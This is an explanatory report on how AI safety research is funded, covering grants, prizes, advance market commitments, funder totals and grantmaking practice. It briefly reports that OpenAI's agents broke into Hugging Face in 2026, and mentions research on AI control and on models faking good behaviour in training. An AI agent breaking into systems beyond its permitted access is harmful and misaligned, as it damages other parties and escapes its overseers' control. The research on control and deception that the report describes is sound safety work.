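# How AI safety research is funded: philanthropic grants, DARPA-style programmes, prizes and advance market commitments

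## Who pays for AI safety research, and the ways a payment can be arranged

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), evaluation (measuring what a model can do and tends to do) and security work, such as protecting a model from theft or stopping it from breaking out of a test environment. Researchers work in universities, nonprofit institutes, government bodies, start-ups and AI companies. A few large philanthropies, several governments and the AI companies pay for nearly all of the research.

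The field was tiny until recently. Donors gave it around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million by the same account, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. (Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.) The guide's best guess is that philanthropists had put under $5 billion into the field in total by mid-2026.

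AI safety research needs donors because companies left to themselves will buy too little of it, since whoever pays for it keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a method for detecting deception in language models costs $10 million to develop and would prevent $100 million of expected damage. If the company that develops it would have suffered only $4 million of that damage, it would lose $6 million on the work. A rational company therefore won't develop the method, although everyone together would be $90 million better off with it. Once the method is published, competitors can use it free. Economists call such research a public good and generally predict that markets will underpay for it.

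The prediction does not apply equally to all safety work. Customers want models that follow instructions and keep secrets, so companies have ordinary commercial reasons to fund that research. The shortfall is worst where the harm would fall on outsiders, or where the work is valuable only if whoever does it is independent of the company. Donors often cite Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their users. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, whether such an organisation would exist without donors. Berger said that it clearly would not, and that philanthropy should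 pay for these public goods until governments are ready to regulate. He has an interest in the answer, having given Redwood $36 million the previous November. But the state institutes in the US and UK have struggled to keep their staff, and it is hard to name a commercial buyer for an investigation like the one at Hugging Face.

### Paying before and paying after

Four features are enough to distinguish the ways of paying: when the money arrives, who judges whether the work deserves it, who bears the cost if the work fails, and what the funder must specify beforehand.

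Push funding is money paid before the work is done, on the strength of a proposal or a person. The main example is the ordinary grant. A grantmaker, who finds, investigates and recommends grants for a funder, decides that a team is worth backing, and the team gets the money whether or not the research produces useful results. A salary on an AI company's safety team is also push funding. So is funding from a research programme modelled on DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, but this money comes in instalments, and a programme director can stop or redirect a team between them.

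In pull funding, the funder promises money for a result and pays only if somebody delivers it. An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever reaches a stated goal. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise the purchase of, a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a stated standard. A retrospective prize rewards finished work, so its judges can see how the work turned out. It acts as pull funding only if researchers expect it when deciding what to work on.

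| Way of paying | When the money arrives | Who judges | Who bears the cost of failure | What the funder specifies beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | Grantmakers, from a proposal | The funder | Little: a topic, or only a person |
| DARPA-style programme | In stages, during the work | A programme director | The funder, up to the stage where the director stops | A programme goal and milestones |
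| Inducement prize | After someone reaches the goal | A judging panel or a fixed test | The entrants | The goal and how to test for it |
| Advance market commitment | As buyers take the product | A judging panel, against the standard | The developers and their investors | A standard, a price and a quantity |
| Retrospective prize | After the work, sometimes years after | Judges who know the outcome | The researchers, or whoever lent them money | Almost nothing beyond the kind of work |

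The last column matters most for AI safety. A funder who can specify exactly what it wants can let researchers choose their own methods and pay whoever succeeds. A funder who can't must rely on somebody's judgement, either of proposed work (a grant) or of completed work (a retrospective prize). Nobody has yet written a specification for an aligned AI system that experts would accept as they accept a standard for a vaccine, though narrower goals are easier to specify.

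Researchers who work towards a retrospective prize need income before it is awarded. One proposed remedy is the impact certificate, a tradable claim on any reward that a project may later receive. The researchers sell the claim to an investor and use the money to do the work. The investor carries the risk of failure, and the judge still waits for the outcome before deciding on the reward.

### What a reward has to cover

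Pull funding works only if somebody decides to enter, and there is a simple condition for that. Call the team's cost *C*, the reward *R*, and the team's chance of being paid *p*. A team that cares only about the average outcome enters if

*p* × *R* ≥ *C*

which is the same as *R* ≥ *C* / *p*. A project that costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of earning the reward therefore needs a reward of at least $10 million. That is the break-even point, and at exactly $10 million the team is indifferent.

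The funder pays $10 million one time in five, so pull funding costs it $2 million on average, the same as a grant. Funders sometimes object that pull funding is expensive, but that objection is mistaken as stated. The funder also avoids paying for failures, and pull funding, unlike a grant, discourages teams that doubt they will succeed. A team that privately thinks its chance is 5% would need $40 million, so it would not take part, though it might still write a good grant proposal.

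Several things push the necessary reward above $10 million, though. The largest is dislike of risk. Suppose a team values money logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of its wealth is worth as much to it as the last, and suppose it has $10 million in the bank. If it enters, it has $8 million left, plus *R* with a 20% chance. It enters only if

0.8 × ln(8) + 0.2 × ln(8 + *R*) ≥ ln(10)

with sums in millions, and that works out at a reward of about $16.4 million. A team with $5 million in the bank needs about $35.6 million. With $3 million, the answer is $240 million or so, which is a way of saying that no realistic prize will tempt it. A team with $100 million needs only $10.4 million. Most AI safety nonprofits are small, and a small nonprofit may not be able to borrow the $2 million at all. Pull funding on its own therefore favours rich entrants, and in this field the rich entrants are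 mostly AI companies.

Delay and competition raise the reward a funder must offer. If the reward comes three years after the spending and the team's capital costs 10% a year, a $10 million reward must rise to $13.3 million. If three identical teams enter and only one can win, each team's chance of winning falls from 20% to about 16%, and the reward must rise to $12.3 million before the third will join. In return, the funder gets a 49% chance that at least one team succeeds, up from 20% with a single team.

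The chance of being paid, *p* in the formula, is the chance of doing the work successfully multiplied by the chance that the judging panel recognises it. If the panel fails to recognise half of all sound results, a team with a 20% chance of success has a 10% chance of payment, and the break-even reward doubles to $20 million. A panel can also reward bad work, which attracts dishonest entrants. Someone who can produce a plausible but worthless entry for $200,000, with a 5% chance of fooling the panel, would collect an average of $500,000 from a $10 million prize, so entering is worthwhile for them too. A prize with a careless panel is therefore worse than a grant with a careless grantmaker in one respect, because it attracts everyone who thinks they can fool the panel.

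### The funders and their sums

Nearly all the money in AI safety today is push funding. Manifund, a platform that itself makes grants, keeps the most complete public account of who gives what, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Most of the figures below come from its 1 November 2026 edition. Coefficient Giving also gives its own count in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

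| Source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m or $409m | over $1bn | Commitments, some for two or three years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An outside estimate; no published list of grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Money that donors move on its advice; the 2026 figure is a target from a page since removed |
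| Macroscopic | $30m | up to $100m | The 2026 plan covers all its focus areas |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly recommendations that its donors then pay |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | The 2026 figure is an estimate |
| UK government programmes | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | One pooled fund of over £27m includes private money |
| US government programmes | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | One university programme makes awards of about $1.5m each |
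| NVIDIA | none promised yet | $250m over five years | Computing time at NVIDIA's own valuation |
| Equity in safety start-ups | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | Investment, which is not the same as research spending |
| AI companies' in-house research | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | Salaries and computing inside the companies |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mostly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Its own staff find and choose most of the grants. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Longview advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and also gives to animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund developed around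 funding from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses the S-process, in which several judges state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant and software turns their answers into an allocation. Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, favours academics.

The table omits seven smaller or newer funders. Manifund's full list of thirteen adds up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Both totals are loose upper estimates of what the thirteen funders moved or will move, because the same dollar can be counted more than once.

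The same money often appears in more than one total. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants and has a separate entry in Manifund's list. Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient's money, and in 2026 he is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and has put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar procedure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient also directed over $200 million from other donors that year across all causes, and money from a donor who takes advice from two organisations may be counted in both their totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's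 principal supporters, so adding that $30 million to the funders' own figures would count much of it twice.

The two figures for Coefficient's 2025 giving, $409 million and $351 million, both come from Coefficient. The higher one is Manifund's sum of two funds in Coefficient's public grants database: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. It is too high for AI alone, because the GCR fund also pays for work on other risks and for the effective altruism movement. The lower one is what Coefficient says it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It is the better figure for technical safety research and the training of people to do it, but it may be too low for AI as a whole because that description leaves out AI policy. The $351 million cannot all come from the Navigating Transformative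 AI Fund, which shows a smaller total for the year, so some of the difference between the two figures must lie in grants that the database files elsewhere, dates differently or omits. The database entries also change, and the GCR fund's 2025 total dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026.

A bigger problem than double counting is that "gave" can mean three different things. A pledge is a statement of intent, an approval (or commitment) is a decision to pay a named recipient, often over years, and a cash payment is money actually transferred. Coefficient reports commitments, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Researchers will spend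 a good part of that in 2027 and 2028, so the jump from $351 million to over $1 billion overstates how much more research happened in 2026. Coefficient's public figures may also measure different things. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts Coefficient's giving for all causes in 2026 at $2 billion, with about half going to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Adding over $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, before counting farm animals or anything else Coefficient funds. Either the plans grew during the year or the $2 billion and the $1 billion use different definitions of giving.

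The gap is wider for the OpenAI Foundation. By late September 2026, it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, as cited by Manifund. Its stated goal of $1 billion in a year refers to approvals. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in "AI resilience", a programme that covers model safety, biological and cyber defence, and the effects of AI on young people. Five months later it had not published a list of these grants. The $250 million in the table is therefore a guess about a programme of which AI safety research is one part.

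Pledges are the weakest category. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have materialised and that the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

### Governments, start-ups and the companies themselves

Some tallies of the field's grants show government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, which may be right for that year, but their own figures don't support the claim for later years. In 2023 the UK set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) with a budget far larger than earlier public grants, and Coefficient Giving gave much less than it does now. The tallies count itemised grants and omit donors' yearly totals. One totals only about $335 million from all sources between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026, but Coefficient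 alone committed $519 million in less time, with $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. To stay ahead, governments would have had to spend several hundred million dollars a year that nobody has itemised.

Governments may be spending more on AI safety research than their grants show, because state institutes also employ their own researchers. No reliable yearly total separates this research from the institutes' other work. The government funding that is publicly visible is modest compared with philanthropic funding. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which belongs with the director-led programmes, as does the British research agency ARIA, is a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so not all of the money is public. In the US, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run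 AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

In October 2026 the chip-maker NVIDIA committed computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, which would rank among the larger lines in the table. But the valuation is NVIDIA's own, and computing time costs the company less to provide than its price suggests. It is worth the full price only to researchers who would otherwise have bought that much of it, and it cannot be used to pay salaries.

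Equity in safety start-ups is confusing for a different reason. A company that sells, say, tools for monitoring AI agents spends some of an investor's money on research and some on sales staff, and the investor hopes to get it all back. Coefficient has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid having a financial stake in firms that its policy work might affect. Manifund reports that, according to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Nobody has published how much of that will go to AI safety rather than biosecurity.

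AI companies' own spending, the last row of the table, may be the largest source of funding, and outsiders know the least about it. These companies employ many safety researchers and give them access to computing that no nonprofit could afford. There is no reliable figure for what this costs. Better disclosure would help only up to a point, because the same experiment can make a model both less dangerous and easier to sell, and a company has every reason to describe it publicly as safety research. Comparisons of safety spending between companies and donors are therefore mostly guesswork.

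### The money that AI shares may bring

Far larger sums are in prospect. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), published in May 2026 by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, gives the most widely quoted estimate, about $370 billion from three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company then valued at $850 billion came to $220 billion. The seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Ransohoff valued their pledge at $90 billion, assuming they held a combined 13% of a company worth $900 billion. She put down $60 billion for Anthropic's other employees, many of whom have set shares aside for charity under a company matching scheme. She then supposed that the owners would want to spend a tenth of the total each year, or $37 billion, and noted that this could approach $100 billion if valuations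 doubled and donors aimed for 15%.

This money is for every cause, from malaria to scientific research. Ransohoff called her estimate napkin math, and any step could be wrong, especially the spending rate. She defended 10% as conservative because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose owners recommend the grants) 20–25%. One participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objected that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away more like 1% or 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to make them give more. At that rate $370 billion yields $4–6 billion a year. The two rates aren't fully comparable, since the lower one is a share of everything the rich own and Ransohoff's is a share of money already meant for charity. But the difference matters little for the Anthropic founders, because at present they still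 own the money they mean to give away.

Events since May have made her valuations out of date. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest share sale on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), so existing shareholders, who might give their proceeds away, received only about $2 billion. The listing matters to charities because it sets a market price for the shares these holders kept and will in time let them sell. Many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published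 by KSL.

The value of the founders' pledges changes with Anthropic's share price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found in the company's filing that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. Together, the seven have pledged 80% of their holdings, or about 1.34 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledges by about $1.3 billion. In late October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private share price to reach the figure in that title. At the offer price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, the figure in most headlines. The shares closed their first day at around $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which made the pledges worth about $131 billion. By 23 November,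 their value had fallen to about $118 billion. Ransohoff had overestimated the founders' share of the company, which The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts at about 10%, but had underestimated the company's value by more.

The pledges are not legally binding. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves timing, amounts and recipients open. The firmest part of the prospective giving, which Ransohoff did not count, is the 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5% of the company, that Anthropic has put into a Public Benefit Fund. Faisal values them at roughly $74 billion at the 23 November price. The company also matches employees' donations at up to three to one. *'Voluntary, revocable'*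 (Canelakes, 2026) points out that all of this giving consists of stock, so the share price limits its size.

OpenAI has not gone public and does not plan to before 2027. The Paypers reported that it was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the OpenAI Foundation still holds 26%, its stake at that price would be worth $325 billion, several times the size of any Anthropic founder's pledge. The stake also already belongs to a charity, unlike any Anthropic founder's share. Even at Ransohoff's figure of $220 billion, the stake, the founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund total more than $410 billion, excluding employee donations. Her estimate of the assets has therefore held up rather well, but the spending rate so far has not. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year is less than 0.5% of $220 billion, and it is for funding approved, not necessarily paid out.

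Neither the foundation nor the founders have promised a particular share to AI safety. Even five per cent of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund's thirteen funders together expect to give to the field in 2026. At the 1% spending rate that the sceptics find in the historical record, that share would be $185 million a year, about half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Coefficient says it is planning for the money but is unsure how much will arrive or when, and that it is spending more now partly so that organisations exist to use the money if it comes.

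## Foundation staff who choose grants in advance

A few dozen people at foundations and advisory groups direct most of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and they decide which researchers to back before anyone knows how the research will turn out. Grantmakers say that judging applications is the smaller part of their work. After a year on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that "grantmakers don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them." He spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing descriptions of research he wanted to fund, pitching ideas to promising researchers and pushing applicants towards more ambitious plans.

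Mendel's best example began when Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to buy computing time for an experiment. Mendel talked to him several times, urged him to think bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something in formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. They founded Theorem, a start-up that later got into the accelerator Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. Examiners judging the original application could only have approved or rejected the $10,000 request.

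Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when nobody suitable has applied, his AI governance team at Coefficient identifies a gap, headhunts a founder for a project that would fill it, and helps the founder start quickly. His examples of gaps include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. He has also advertised for recruiters to do the headhunting, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*.

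Julian Hazell did something similar with an existing organisation when he was a grantmaker at Coefficient. He noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), until then a research group, start one in practical policy skills. IAPS had considered the idea before, but according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and a grant led it to go ahead. Other grantmakers find board members for their grantees or arrange media training. One flew abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

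The case for leaving these choices to expert staff is much like the case for venture capital. A grantmaker who sees dozens of related projects from the inside, including those that are quietly failing, knows things that no applicant can put in a proposal, and can act before a proposal exists. This argument is strong when nobody would otherwise have proposed the work. But a grantmaker who helps to write a plan is no longer a neutral judge of it. Once Hazell has suggested the fellowship and offered to pay for it, IAPS has a reason to like the idea and he has a reason to think it went well.

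### From the first conversation to renewal

Grantmakers start by looking for people with interesting ideas. They go to conferences, publish calls for proposals, and read new work, then ask the people they find what they would do with a million dollars.

When AI safety grantmakers investigate a proposal, they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, according to 80,000 Hours. They calculate less than their talk of cost-effectiveness might suggest, though calculation helps with smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass. Much of the work is judging people. Applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves, so grantmakers also talk to the applicants' former colleagues and to neutral experts. One grantmaker said that he looks for the quickest reason to say no, which leaves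 more time for strong proposals and spares weak applicants a long wait.

The grantmaker then sets the terms. The money may be unrestricted, or it may cover only part of what the applicant wants to do. Sometimes the grantmaker promises more money if the team reaches agreed milestones, which makes the grant more like a DARPA-style programme.

Next, the grantmaker writes up the case for whoever approves the grant. A good write-up shows what the decision depends on and how strong the evidence is, so that a senior colleague can agree quickly or object for the right reason. Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to encourage top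 mathematicians to work on AI safety. The donor can still overrule the staff, and Good Ventures has withdrawn from whole areas that Coefficient wanted to fund.

After the payment, the grantmaker and grantee may talk as rarely as once a year or as often as every other week. Renewal can go badly even when the decision is right. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantmakers who thought they had told a grantee that the work was falling short, only for the grantee to be shocked when the money stopped.

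MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, has an unusually long public record of grant renewals. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says the first grant was $250,000 in 2019, for what was then a side project by some students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The public entries for the programme itself start later, so the 2019 money may have gone to a forerunner. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended $195,000 for a two-month programme, following an earlier grant that May. In April 2022 it gave $1,008,127 for a second cohort, according to a copy of the grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*. It gave $2,047,268 for a third cohort that November.

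Open Philanthropy recommended less for the fourth cohort, in 2023, than the third had received: $428,942 through one charity and, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, $1,240,840 through another. A grant of $23,648,000 over two years followed in May 2025. The copy of that grant's entry in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* carries a warning that it failed a source check, but the figure is almost certainly right, because MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient in July 2025, $20 less than half the grant.

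The public entries list each grant's recipient, sum and purpose, and mention the previous grant, so anyone can trace the funding from $195,000 to nearly $12 million a year. But readers can't learn from them why the grantmaker renewed its support, or why that support dipped in 2023 and then grew so much.

### Calls for researchers, calls for founders and advice to donors

Grantmakers can also invite applications from people they don't know. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the technical team offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. The team starred its eight favourites, including tests of whether a model fakes good behaviour during training and tests of the systems that constrain and monitor untrustworthy models. It warned that proposals in three other areas would have to meet a high bar. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect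 an answer within two weeks. Successful applicants then submitted a full proposal with a research plan and budget, and Coefficient aimed to decide within about two months of receiving it. Grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research institute.

Coefficient does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many succeeded or how much of the $40 million it spent, so applicants and other outsiders can't tell how selective its grantmakers were. Its technical team gave over $140 million in 2025, by Mendel's count, up from $40 million the year before, but that covers everything the team funded. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 800 applications, a shortlist of 101 and 60 grants for the first round of its Alignment Project, a success rate of about one in thirteen.

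Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, is a call for founders. It borrows its stages from venture capital. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the ranges:

| Stage | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9–18 months to test an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | 18–36 months to launch and grow an organisation |
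| Scale | $20m to over $200m | A large new organisation, or the expansion of one with a strong record |

A grant at the top of the range would exceed everything the technical team gave in 2025, and the call is too new to have a track record. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then pitch to the team in a short meeting, though the strongest may skip the proposal. Founders whose work is going well can ask for the next stage after three months instead of waiting for the first grant to run out. Coefficient Giving will also consider companies if they are public-benefit corporations, which have a social purpose written into their charter. It does not promise to answer everyone, and it automatically rejects submissions that its software flags as AI-written. That rule may lose Coefficient some founders, since plenty of competent people now draft with AI. To widen the field, Coefficient's *About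 Project Tailwind* offers a bounty for successful referrals and describes a network of talent scouts.

An adviser at Longview Philanthropy investigates a grant much as a foundation's staff would, but then has to convince the donor, who usually knows less about the field and cares more about whether the project is exciting. The donor can veto the grant, which is a check on the adviser, though the donor's reasons may have little to do with the research. Contributors to Longview's pooled fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, give up that veto. The fund's appeal for donations, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, promises that expert grantmakers will examine budgets and track records for them and can act on urgent opportunities within days.

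Schmidt Sciences issues calls for proposals aimed at academics. Professors already have a salary and a laboratory, so a grant can pay for research rather than for running an organisation. Academics can also apply to several funders. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, won two grants from Coefficient's 2025 call and also has an award from Schmidt Sciences, according to a university announcement on the listings site Granted AI.

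### What the claimed successes rest on

Coefficient Giving has made AI safety grants since 2015 and thinks they have gone well. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists its best examples. Coefficient funded Cybench, a test of models' hacking ability from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which evaluators now use on new models before release. It supported Redwood Research's early work on control, a line of research the UK AI Security Institute later took up. It also funded BlueDot Impact, whose courses had trained over 4,500 people, and MATS, which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

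Outsiders can check that people use this work. The best recent evidence is OpenAI's decision to call in Redwood after the attack on Hugging Face, which Smith reported independently. But use does not show the funding's counterfactual effect, meaning what happened only because of it. For example, suppose 80 of every 100 MATS alumni work in the field, but 60 of them would have done so anyway. The programme has then added 20 people, and the grants cost four times as much per additional person as the figure of 80 implies. The true number could be much better, but a programme that admits only a small fraction of its applicants will pick many people who would have done well without it.

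There is testimony about particular grants. Theorem's founders told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without his money. Catherine Brewer, another Coefficient grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major lab to start an organisation with Coefficient's seed funding. Both had other offers, and she thinks Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. These accounts are specific and quite believable, but they come from people who gave or received the money. None of them shows how much a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, which is the result Coefficient wants.

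Coefficient's best-known target is for each dollar to do 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That target doesn't help here because, as 80,000 Hours points out, Coefficient applies it to global health and wellbeing and not to AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that Coefficient would not make its AI grants if it thought they did much less good, which is reasonable as a guess about what Coefficient believes.

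Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the grants Good Ventures would drop first if it had slightly less to spend. The comparison is with those marginal grants, not with Coefficient's average grant. The claim rests partly on the fact that Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups, and that some grantees need a variety of donors to look independent. New donors may also notice opportunities that Coefficient has missed, and Coefficient thinks the field as a whole has too little money.

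Each reason is plausible, and the second lends itself to a calculation. Many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from somebody else can allow Good Ventures to give another. Suppose a dollar to such a grantee does *v* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. The outside donor's dollar adds *v*. The dollar it unlocks adds only *v* − 1, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on a marginal grant worth 1. The total is

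*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

A grantee 1.5 times as good as the margin therefore gives the outside donor a multiple of 2, and one 3 times as good gives a multiple of 5. So the range does not require extraordinary grantees if Coefficient counts the unlocked money, but Coefficient doesn't say whether it does. It published no calculation behind the range and cites no outside check. The claim appears in an appeal to people who might give at least $250,000 a year on its advice, so the range is best read as the sincere opinion of an organisation trying to attract those donors.

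Defenders of this self-assessed record reply that much of the best evidence is private. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient's staff have learned from watching hundreds of grants over more than a decade, with information about grantees that outsiders lack. Privacy is a fair reason not to publish every file, but Coefficient could let outside reviewers read a sample in confidence and compare how funded projects and narrowly rejected ones turned out. Its failures deserve outside review too. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post called the early grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what went wrong.

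### Slow decisions and familiar people

Coefficient has largely conceded that it was too slow. When a commenter asked why several well-regarded groups were still short of money, Muehlhauser answered that some were waiting for renewal, and that his staff couldn't re-examine every grantee's needs every few months. He also said that some could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Coefficient is trying to fix the delays with the new approval rules and larger grants that last for years. But one-signature approval leaves fewer people to catch a mistake, and Mendel's team had only three investigators in 2025, each responsible for about $47 million. Twelve days also leaves little time to find people who think a $10 million idea is a bad one.

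A foundation can also be slow to change its mind, and no approval rule will fix that. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and says it was still catching up in 2025. A smaller donor group, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already funding some of that research independently. When one funder supplies more than half the money, the field is likely to neglect whatever that funder overlooks. Coefficient gives this as a reason for wanting more funders.

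The objection about personal networks is harder to answer. Grantmakers who rely on judgement will understand some people and ideas better than others. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this in its 2025 call, describing its list of research areas as biased towards those its evaluators knew. When Muehlhauser named four grantmakers whom Coefficient had hired early in their careers, a commenter replied that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows can work as junior grantmakers on Coefficient's team and co-lead its investigations, so a programme that depends on Coefficient's money also helps to train its staff.

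Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, reply that Coefficient deliberately funds experts who disagree with it and with each other. They cite two papers, both from groups Coefficient had funded, that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people make biological weapons. They also mention an essay contest on AI risk whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged their own thinking. These examples are good evidence that Coefficient tolerates unwelcome conclusions, but weaker evidence that it considers people it doesn't know, because an organisation can fund disagreement among people it already knows. The open calls are a better answer, and figures on how many winners had no earlier connection to Coefficient or its grantees would make that answer convincing.

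Foundation staff may also fail to recognise promising ideas. In a comment on Mendel's post, a critic who had three calls with Coefficient wrote that it could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers had the technical understanding to see which proposals might help. The 2025 call for proposals gives this some support, since new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems were among the three areas with a high bar. The critic sent Coefficient the names of about ten people who might fill the gap. Many did not want to leave research for a foundation job, but were interested in having their own budget to give away.

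## Many independent judges: the S-process, regranting and small fast grants

Regranting means giving people their own budgets to make grants from, and several funders do it in some form. They think no single office should choose which research gets money. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a dozen part-time judges compete for influence over its donors' giving. Oliver Habryka, who helped build SFF's S-process, opened a similar system to other donors in July 2026 under the name Lightcone Commons. Austin Chen's Manifund gives budgets to individuals, who make grants publicly and without needing anyone's agreement.

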